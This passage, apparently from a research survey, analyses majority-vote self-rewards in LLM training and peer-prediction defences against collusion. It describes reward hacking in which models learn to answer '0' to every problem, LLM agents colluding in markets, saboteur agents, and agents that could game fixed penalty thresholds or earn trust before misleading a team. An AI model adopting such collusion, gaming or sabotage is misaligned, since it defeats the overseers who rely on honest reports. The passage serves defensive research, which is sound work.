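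We can follow this over several rounds by treating the model as having one adjustable number, the log-odds of the majority answer. If that answer has probability p, each update raises its log-odds by an average of √(p(1 − p)) times the step size. With a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large, five successive updates raise the probability from 56% to 68%, 77%, 84%, 88% and then 91%.

The calculation never uses the correct answer. If the nine samples are right, accuracy on this question rises from 56% to 91%. If the seven are right, it falls from 44% to 9%.

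When the vote is close, which answer takes over can depend on luck. An answer with a probability of 56% loses a vote among 16 samples about 22% of the time, and a vote among 64 samples about 13% of the time.

### Clones that give different answers

The 16 samples come from identical parameters, so they are perfect clones. Their answers differ because the program draws each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns. One different word early on can change the reasoning and the result. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so all 16 answers should be the same. Their rewards would then be equal, and the model would learn nothing. The method depends on disagreement among the samples, which each round of training tends to reduce.

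More samples give a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model answering true/false questions is right 80% of the time on every question. The majority is then nearly always right, and training can push accuracy towards 100%. Now suppose the model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 80%, but if training on one question didn't affect the others, accuracy would go to 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The model would become completely consistent, but its average accuracy would still be 80%.

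Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let y* be the model's most probable answer to a question. If the reward is 1 for the most common sampled answer and 0 for any other, training drives the probability of y* to 1, whether or not y* is right. This is slightly idealised, since the most common answer in a small sample can differ from y*. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving away from its original version, which would keep the probability just short of 1.

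The proposition treats each question separately, so it allows a different favourite answer for each. But a single answer to all questions would earn the same reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could match the majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. This is the same uninformative equilibrium as the image labellers always typing "horse". A majority reward gives this strategy the maximum, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule would give it nothing, as would the Bayesian truth serum once everyone predicted the shared answer.

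### Runs that rose and then collapsed

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 samples and tested it on separate competition problems. With 12,000 training problems from MATH, or 919 from past AIME competitions, its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a model trained on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose equally fast at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the problems.

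As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model. The model now wrote nearly random text, followed by almost the same final answer for every problem.

Training on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause this. The samples became unanimous on nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a model can settle on one answer to each of 30 problems, after which all its samples earn the same reward and it stops learning. With a constant supply of new problems, the model never reaches that point, and giving a stock answer becomes the easiest way to be consistent.

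*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a collapse in which the model could still reason correctly on at least some problems. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science problems, with rewards based on a majority vote among 16 samples. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. In two responses from update 846, the model's reasoning reached the right mass for preparing a sugar solution, 68.4 g, and the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, τ₀/k. Both responses nevertheless gave "0" as the final answer and received full reward.

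### Where majority rewards worked

Only one model in Rahman and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved under majority voting without failing later. It had additional training on about a trillion tokens of mathematical material, and it improved in both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen models failed in science, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse in mathematics even as its reward rose.

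Zuo and colleagues had raised the same Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 61.6%. They trained it for ten passes on the 500 test problems, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained for longer on 1,024 other problems and tested on separate ones. A majority reward may therefore be safer for a short run on a fixed set of questions than as a general training method. The model also has to know something about the subject already. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before Zuo and colleagues trained it and none afterwards.

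### Why wrong labels can still help

After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority agreement as the reward, its single answers were more accurate on average than a majority vote among 64 of its original answers. If training on each question changed only the model's answers to that question, its accuracy could not have exceeded that of its original majority vote.

Their explanation is that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority label was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Wrong answers varied so much that, when the label was wrong, most of them did not match it and correctly earned 0.

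Reward accuracy overstates how useful these labels are. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and three of them agree, 13 of the rewards are correct, but GRPO gives each of the three matching errors an advantage of +2.08. With an answer key, all 16 would earn 0 and the problem would have no effect on training. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, argue that this mechanism causes models to converge too quickly and limits what they learn.

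Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each update adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if the gradients from other wrong labels point in the same direction.

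The sum of 100 equally strong pushes is 100 times as strong as one push if they all point the same way, but only about ten times as strong if their directions are unrelated. Pushes from correct labels partly share a direction, so in a batch of B questions their total grows roughly in proportion to B once B is large. The total from unrelated errors grows only as √B, so it becomes small relative to the correct signal in larger batches. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the correct signal, so increasing the batch size does not remove them.

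Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards for one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They flipped some rewards at random and others by a shared rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the update produced by rewards from an answer key. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the corrupted update points away from the correct one. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

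| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key with random errors | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Answer key with errors that follow length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key with errors that follow length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Majority updates also pointed in the correct direction, within the margin of error, for the other four models measured. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the whole batch was still expected to improve accuracy on 82% of them.

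They then trained this model for 20 updates, once with majority labels and once with correct ones, and tested it on MATH-500. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with correct labels. For a vote among 64 answers, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points. Majority training mainly made the model give its most common answer more often, though it also corrected some of those answers. Of the 66 hardest problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. The model had not trained on these problems.

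### Reconciling the gains with the collapses

A model that answers "0" to everything makes the same error across all its questions. Wilson and colleagues' theory predicts that majority rewards will fail for such a model, but it does not explain how a model whose errors mostly cancel out reaches that state.

Their runs may have ended too soon to show it. They covered 5,120 questions (20 updates of 256), whereas Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, with 16 questions per update, peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. There were early signs of trouble. The gap between the reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority run but barely changed in the run with correct labels. The model's output became sharply more random after update 15. Errors also accumulated slightly faster over nine successive updates than they would have if they were unrelated.

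Batch size could explain part of the difference. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared signal starts to dominate at about 37 to 50 questions per batch, well above the 16 that Shafayat and colleagues used. But Rahman and colleagues used 64, and their model still collapsed.

It is also unclear whether training should use fresh questions or repeat old ones. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because errors could build up when questions repeat. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that fresh questions push a model towards a stock answer. Their DAPO run, with 16 questions per update, began to decline before it had used every problem once. Neither study isolated the effect of fresh questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal account of when majority-vote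 labels are reliable.

### Stopping before the collapse

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early, which requires a small set of problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, to detect when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same point, so stopping there preserved most of the gain.

A developer with no answer key can measure how much the model's answers vary. Yang and colleagues track the majority ratio, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer (9/16 in the example above). When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the ratio rose much faster with majority labels than with correct ones, and accuracy levelled off at around update 125, after the ratio had reached its ceiling. Their method weights votes by the model's confidence and reduces the influence of questions with very few distinct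 answers. It averaged 53.8% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 51.6% for ordinary majority training and 78.7% for training on correct answers.

A high majority ratio can mean that the model has collapsed or that the question is easy. Samples agreed almost unanimously by the end of both the successful run on 30 AIME problems and the collapsed run on DAPO. Comparing final answers across unrelated questions would distinguish the two runs, since only the collapsed model kept giving the same answer to different questions. Variety in the reasoning can also mislead. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's responses stayed more varied than Qwen's during training on a few problems with known answers, although Llama learned less. They recommend watching for a reward that has stopped rising while test accuracy stays flat, which suggests that further training will not help.

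### Changing the labels or the model

The stock answer earns reward because the labels change with the model. Shafayat and colleagues prevented this by taking the majority labels from the original model before training began. A model that started answering "0" would then lose its reward on every question where the original majority answer was different. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing labels.

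Wilson and colleagues found a drawback to frozen labels. The labels were nearly as accurate as those from the current model, but training on them produced much less of the correct update. The two findings are compatible if frozen labels make training slower but safer, though nobody has compared the two kinds of label over a long run with large batches.

Another option is to train only on questions that already produce strong agreement. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO questions with the largest majorities, a selection that requires no answer key. The model did not collapse in three passes and performed about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. These filters would exclude a 9–7 split but let through a mistake that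 nearly every sample shares.

Training the model beforehand can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. It then improved under majority voting, whereas a version given the solutions without the reasoning did not. The researchers think the preparation helped because the model's reasoning supported its answers more often.

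### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues propose a reward that depends on how each response reaches its answer. They divide the reasoning into steps and collect every distinct final answer from the samples. At each step, they measure which of these answers the model gives the highest probability, given the reasoning so far. Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer is the most probable, divided by the number of steps.

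Suppose a response has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and its own answer ranks first at every step except 0, 1 and 4. Its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4. The simpler version of the reward subtracts volatility from consistency, which gives 0.3 here, and averages the result over all responses with the same final answer. On MATH-500, average volatility was 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones.

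With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority training and 67.4% for GRPO with correct answers. These gaps are two and four questions out of 500. The reward had a clearer advantage in stability, staying accurate for longer during training than majority rewards did.

Such a reward might catch the "0" habit while it is spreading. A response whose reasoning leads to 68.4 g would score badly for answering "0", as long as another sample still answers 68.4. Once every sample's answer is "0", there is no other answer to compare it with, so every response looks perfectly consistent.

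An outside check can catch an error even when no sample disagrees with it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check the answers before settling on a label, so a popular wrong answer can be rejected. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence.

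## Audits, peer assignment and coalition-proof scoring

A centre that can check even a few answers has evidence that a colluding bloc cannot alter. In spot checks, it secretly picks some tasks, finds the right answers, and rewards agents for accuracy on those tasks instead of agreement with their peers.

### How many answers to check

Suppose two agents in the standard example score each other under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, and both report whether each claim has an even number of letters. On an unaudited claim, each earns 0.5 instead of the honest 0.18, a gain of 0.32. On an audited claim, the letter count gives the right answer only half the time. If the centre pays 1 for a correct answer, each agent expects 0.5 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.3. When the centre audits a fraction a of the claims, honesty pays the pair more if

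0.3a > 0.32(1 − a),

which means auditing more than about 52% of them. Raising the stakes reduces this. If a correct answer on an audited claim pays 10, about 10% is enough. Auditing 1% would work if it paid about 106, but an agent's income would then depend mostly on a handful of claims.

These audit rates make honesty better for the pair as a whole. The centre has to audit more claims to persuade one agent to stop colluding while the other continues, because the agent that stops earns nothing on unaudited claims and so gives up 0.5 on each. At equal stakes, the centre has to audit 62.5% of claims.

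The agents must also be unable to guess which claims the centre will audit. If only some kinds of claim can be checked, agents can learn to be honest about those and collude on the rest.

### Whether to keep peer prediction

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue that a centre that can spot-check tasks may do better to drop peer prediction and pay a flat amount for unaudited tasks, so that agents gain nothing by colluding. If honesty takes no effort, any audit rate above zero is enough to keep agents honest.

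Honesty usually takes effort. The paper's main example is peer grading, where a student can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance but has to read it to judge its quality. The table assumes that reading a claim subtracts 0.05 from an agent's payoff, that counting letters subtracts nothing, and that a correct answer on an audited claim adds 1.

| Pay for unaudited claims | Audits needed for honesty to pay the group more | Audits needed for one agent to leave the bloc |
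|---|---|---|
| Multi-task rule, all peers in the bloc | 60% | 69% |
| Multi-task rule, half of peers in the bloc | 32% | 46% |
| Flat payment | 17% | 17% |

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare how many audits a flat payment needs to make honesty each agent's best strategy, whatever the others do, with how many peer prediction needs to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. Peer prediction needs at least as many if, without audits or effort costs, agents would earn more by all reporting the free signal. This condition holds for every scheme they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the signals, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and, with a symmetric scoring rule, the robust Bayesian truth serum. The result holds because an agent on a flat payment has only the auditor to consider, whereas peer prediction also gives it a reason to do what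 the other agents do.

They also prove that without audits, no such scheme can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. The centre sees only the reports, so it cannot tell whether they describe an essay's quality or its length.

The proofs assume that all agents see the same free signal, that it says nothing about quality, and that each agent uses one strategy for every task. They also assume that audits are costly but rewards are not, as with grades or points. There are several possible replies:

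- The comparison sets peer prediction a demanding goal. If agents start out honest and the centre only wants no single agent to gain by deviating, peer prediction needs no audits at all.
- Audits need not be random. Gao and colleagues assume that the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the reports, and suggest that a centre might need fewer if it audited suspicious patterns more often.
- Some questions have no accessible answer. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, make this objection to known-answer questions, and add that they are laborious to write and that paying people to match a trusted reviewer requires knowing whom to trust.

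A flat reward has another drawback when a model is in training. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, so giving a flat reward for unaudited tasks means training only on the audited ones. This is safe, but the model loses whatever it could have learned from the others. The evidence from people is encouraging but limited. Gao and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Wright and colleagues in which spot checks with flat rewards worked well over three years of a large class.

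A layered scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, also from 2015, keeps peer prediction but needs trusted reports only for the top layer of agents. It scores each lower layer against the one above it. In the standard example, a second-layer agent earns 0.18 for honesty and nothing for counting letters, as long as the top layer is honest. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium, provided that the agents know their layers.

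This protection weakens if one operator has agents in both layers. Suppose the operator has one fully audited agent at the top and ten below that are scored against it. If all eleven count letters, the top agent loses 0.3 per claim, but the other ten gain 0.32 each.

### Random and hidden peers

Choosing peers at random takes far fewer resources than auditing. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents form a bloc, and the centre draws each agent's peer at random from the other 999. A bloc member is then paired with another member only 1.9% of the time. The member earns less than 0.01 on average for reporting the letter count, but would earn almost 0.18 for reporting honestly.

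The centre must also hide peer assignments from the agents. An agent that knows its peer can report the letter count when the peer is an ally and its honest signal otherwise. It then earns 0.5 when paired with an ally and 0.18 when paired with anyone else, so even a bloc of two profits.

In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculated exactly how large a bloc can be before honesty stops being its best strategy under Miller and colleagues' peer prediction. They average each agent's score over all its peers, which gives the same expected payment as scoring it against one random peer. In the standard example, the limit is 36% of the other agents, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Among 100 agents, no bloc of 36 or fewer can raise its members' average pay with any rule for turning signals into reports, but a bloc of 37 can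 by always reporting "true".

The limit rises to about 53% if members join a bloc only when they expect to gain whichever signal they receive. A member that promised to say "true" and then receives a "false" signal expects to lose money against honest peers, so the bloc has to be larger. The lower figure applies to models in training because they respond to average rewards. Changing the scoring rule may not help much. In an example with unequal signals, Han and colleagues found that replacing the Brier rule with a logarithmic one raised the limit from 26.7% to 27.5% of the other agents.

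Random assignment can't help when most of the possible peers follow the same rule. If 60% of agents have drifted into counting letters, a random peer will be one of them about 60% of the time, even without any coordination. Random assignment does reduce the auditing needed against blocs of intermediate size. When half of an agent's peers belong to the bloc and honesty takes no effort, the audit rate needed to make universal honesty more rewarding falls from 52% to 19%.

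### Payments that resist a bloc

Without audits, a centre can still choose payments that make some kinds of collusion unprofitable. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) observe that even an excellent product occasionally disappoints someone. Honest ratings should therefore fall short of unanimity, so the centre can pay more for near-agreement than for complete agreement.

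Their method needs at least four reports. Suppose four agents in the standard example each earn 1 when exactly two of the other three agree with them. If the others are honest, an agent earns 0.33 on average by reporting honestly and 0.15 by misreporting. If all four always say "true", or all count letters, they earn nothing.

One version adds a tiny payment for an agent that disagrees with the other three when they all agree. This removes the equilibria in which all four give the same answer, but a three-to-one split is then an equilibrium. The three earn 1 each and the fourth earns almost nothing, which should discourage agents from choosing to be the fourth. However, agents that judge thousands of claims could take turns, using some feature of the text to decide whose turn it is. Each would then average about 0.75, more than twice the honest reward. Jurca and Faltings exclude side payments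 in this setting, but taking turns has much the same effect as side payments.

For questions with two answers, they also prove several limits on what any payment can do:

- If agents learn how the others will report before reporting themselves, no payment can make honesty strictly better for every signal. An agent's payment for a given answer would be the same whatever its own signal was.
- If all the agents can agree in advance on different roles, some dishonest equilibrium always remains, although the centre can make it pay badly.
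- If more than half the agents collude, no payment can make honesty each colluder's best strategy whatever the other colluders report. There are enough colluders to offset any pattern of honest reports.
- If everyone colludes and shares the proceeds, no payment works at all.

In simulations of 5,000 random problems, more than 95% had payments that could resist a colluding bloc of half the agents. Collusion-resistant payments cost little more than ordinary peer prediction when less than a third of the agents colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above that share.

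Jurca and Faltings show that payments can make honesty the best strategy even for a single operator that controls all but one of the reports and cares only about its total income. The centre treats the number of "true" reports from the operator's identities as a forecast of the one independent report, and pays the operator by scoring that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

The proof assumes that each identity has its own signal, but in the standard example the idea also works when several identities share one signal. Suppose an operator with nine identities has one signal, "true", and expects the tenth report to be "true" with probability 68%. Nine "true" reports would imply a forecast of about 80%. The operator does best to submit five "true" and four "false" reports, which imply exactly 68% because opposite signals cancel, leaving the nine reports with the weight of one.

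These payments become very expensive once the operator controls more than about half the reports. All these schemes require the centre to know the prior probabilities, the accuracy of the signals and the size of the bloc. Jurca and Faltings expect payments designed for a large operator to deter smaller ones too, but they did not prove it.

### Agents that want to do damage

The colluders discussed so far want money, so the right payments can change their behaviour. Schoenebeck and colleagues aim to keep the other agents honest when some of the crowd collude to sabotage the scheme, regardless of what they are paid.

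The method pays each agent for the information its reports share with those of others, measured by the sum of the positive Δ entries, as in correlated agreement. Saboteurs can distort the estimates of Δ, so the centre uses a learning algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted data. With enough tasks and agents, honest reporting is as close to an equilibrium as desired, whatever the saboteurs do. No other equilibrium pays appreciably more than honesty, and agents who ignore their signals earn strictly less.

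The centre needs no prior knowledge of the signals, but it needs many similar tasks. One result that Schoenebeck and colleagues build on tolerates corruption in at most 1 in 900 batches of data. If a batch is one agent's answers, that allows only ten saboteurs among 9,000 agents. The guarantee also assumes that every other agent applies one strategy to each signal separately, so it does not cover otherwise ordinary agents that all drift into counting letters.

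*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives a higher limit for a scheme based on correlated agreement. Honesty remains the best strategy with up to half the participants hostile if the honest ones are as accurate as possible, but the limit falls if they are less accurate. For example, if the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the honest crowd is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is about 43%.

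### Thresholds from distributed computing

Engineers face a similar problem when some computers in a network are faulty. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that computers exchanging unsigned messages can reach agreement despite arbitrary faults only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. A faulty machine can send conflicting messages to different neighbours, and the others can't tell which machine is faulty. Having every machine report directly to a trusted collector avoids this problem, and a majority vote then works as long as fewer than half are faulty.

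Peer scoring usually has such a collector, so one half is the closer comparison. But correct computers all give the same answer, whereas honest agents make mistakes. If honest agents are right 80% of the time, a bloc that always gives the wrong answer can win a majority vote in a large group once it exceeds 37.5% of the members. Engineers also assume that correct machines stay correct, but in peer scoring a growing bloc can make honesty less profitable and so attract new members. In Jurca and Faltings' simulations of payments, costs also begin to climb at one third, but that threshold is unrelated to the one in the computer proof.

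### Weighting agents by their record

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a system in which the bloc was a majority. Three of five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors, and the other two tried to answer correctly. Every agent starts with the same credibility score. After each question, a stronger outside model marks the team's answer from −1 to 1, and the system updates each agent's score by

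new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × mark),

where η sets the speed of learning. An agent that contributed heavily to a bad answer therefore loses the most influence over later ones. The system estimates contributions either by calculating how the mark would change without each agent's answer or by asking a judge model.

When agents exchanged messages over random links, weighting by credibility raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5% for teams of Qwen2.5-7B and from 39.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Most other results also improved, but accuracy on research questions fell by seven points with one arrangement of Mistral-7B agents.

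This does not contradict the proof that payments fail against a majority, because the marks come from outside the group. If the agents' own majority supplied the marks, the three saboteurs would gain credibility and the two honest agents would lose it. The system is closer to auditing every answer than to peer scoring. The saboteurs also followed a fixed prompt, whereas an agent that adapted could answer well until it was trusted and then mislead the team on an important question.

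### Deposits

A centre can make a few audits more effective by requiring deposits that cheaters forfeit. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for groups of learning agents, shows that the deterrent depends on the deposit multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the centre flags cheaters and honest agents.

That difference is small when the centre judges single answers. In the standard example, honest agents get 20% of audited claims wrong, compared with 50% for agents that count letters. If agents lose a deposit for every wrong answer, a deposit large enough to cancel the bloc's gain of 0.32 per unaudited claim costs honest agents about 0.21, more than the 0.18 they earn.

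Audits work better when the centre judges many of an agent's answers together. Suppose each agent judges 5,000 claims, the centre audits 50, and an agent forfeits its deposit if it gets more than 17 of them wrong. The centre then flags about 98% of agents that count letters but only 0.6% of honest ones. Colluding on the other 4,950 claims would gain an agent 1,584, so a deposit of about 1,620 removes the profit. An honest agent loses only about 10 on average, but it must deposit nearly twice the 891 it expects to earn. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the same trade-off in markets for AI agents, where larger stakes discourage cheating but make honest work more expensive.

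Even this deposit would not stop partial collusion. If two agents count letters on a fifth of the claims, each gains about 317. The centre flags each of them only about 8% of the time, so the expected loss from forfeiture is much smaller than the gain.

Deposits also require a trustworthy holder. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proves that deposits can sustain cooperation in games with a known end, where it would otherwise break down, but only if an intermediary can commit to the refund rule. A program on a blockchain could serve as that intermediary.

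### Paying members to inform

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses deposits to turn colluders against one another. The system is for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit on joining. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, and the agents it exposes pay a penalty. To discourage false accusations, the informer also puts up a deposit, which it loses if the report proves invalid. Encryption hides the informer's identity, even from the system's manager.

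In simulated and physical tests, the method led members to inform on their blocs and brought performance close to the level without collusion. Running the payment contract cost about $0.30.

The reward for informing has to exceed what the informer would have gained by staying in the bloc. In the standard example, a member that expects to judge another 1,000 claims with allied peers would want at least 320. Members may also have given the bloc collateral that they would lose by informing. Liu and colleagues list this among the likely countermeasures.

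Informers can't help when agents drifted into the same rule without an agreement, or when a single operator controls all the colluding agents and so has no partner to report it. The system also assumes that an honest manager can verify a report. In peer scoring, messages planning the collusion might be enough to verify one, but identical answers would not be, since shared errors can also produce them.

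### Enforced rules and mere instructions

Penalising agents for colluding has a stronger effect than telling them not to, at least in one simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two language models acted as firms that repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. The study used six pairings of models and 90 runs per condition.

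| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion level, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.1 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.0 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The small change under the written ban was not reliable, and one pair of identical models colluded more with the ban than without it. In the third condition, a program checked for signs of collusion, such as high market concentration. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations, and firms could earn credits by returning to competition. At least one warning or other action occurred in 81 of the 90 runs.

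The logic is the same as for deposits. Colluding stops being worthwhile when

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the profit from colluding. The program's warning signs included concentration and specialisation, which were also the measures of success. Firms could therefore have improved their results partly by avoiding whatever triggered a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

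Peer scoring makes p harder to raise. In the simulated market, the researchers could calculate what competing firms would do and treat large departures as evidence of collusion. But a peer-prediction centre has no such baseline for how often honest agents should agree. A program that fined agents for agreeing too often would also fine agents that are accurate or that share the same errors.

### Which defence fits which failure

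Audits are the only defence in the table that addresses all four failures, because the right answer in an audit does not depend on what any agent reports. The last three rows list defences from earlier sections.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | What it assumes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with flat pay elsewhere | All four | Some answers are checkable, and agents can't tell which ones | Strong: proofs and a three-year classroom study |
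| Random, hidden peers | Collusion by a small bloc | Most possible peers are honest | Strong in theory: exact limits on bloc size |
| Payments for near-agreement | Collusion without side payments | The centre knows the signal probabilities | Mixed: proofs, but few people were honest in the *Trick or Treat* games |
| Payments that treat a bloc's reports as one forecast | Sybils | One independent report and a known bloc size | Theoretical, with very high costs for large blocs |
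| Estimates that tolerate corrupted reports | Sabotage by a minority | Many similar tasks and no shared features | Theoretical |
| Credibility weighting | Sabotage, even by a majority | An outside judge marks the team's answers | Moderate: tests on small models with fixed saboteurs |
| Deposits and rewards for informers | Explicit collusion | Honest management and evidence that someone can verify | Limited: one set of simulated and physical tests |
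| Enforced penalties | Collusion with visible signs | The centre knows what honest behaviour looks like | Moderate: 90 runs per condition in one market |
| Memory resets and new partners | Collusion that agents remember | The habit is not in the model's parameters | Moderate: three models in one game, and new partners sometimes resumed colluding |
| Owner limits and payment by stake | Sybils | The centre can identify owners, or wealth is an acceptable basis for influence | Proofs for stakes, little data on how well owner limits work |
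| Sealed first answers | Herding | Agents have no other way to see one another's answers | Strong: theory and several experiments with language models |
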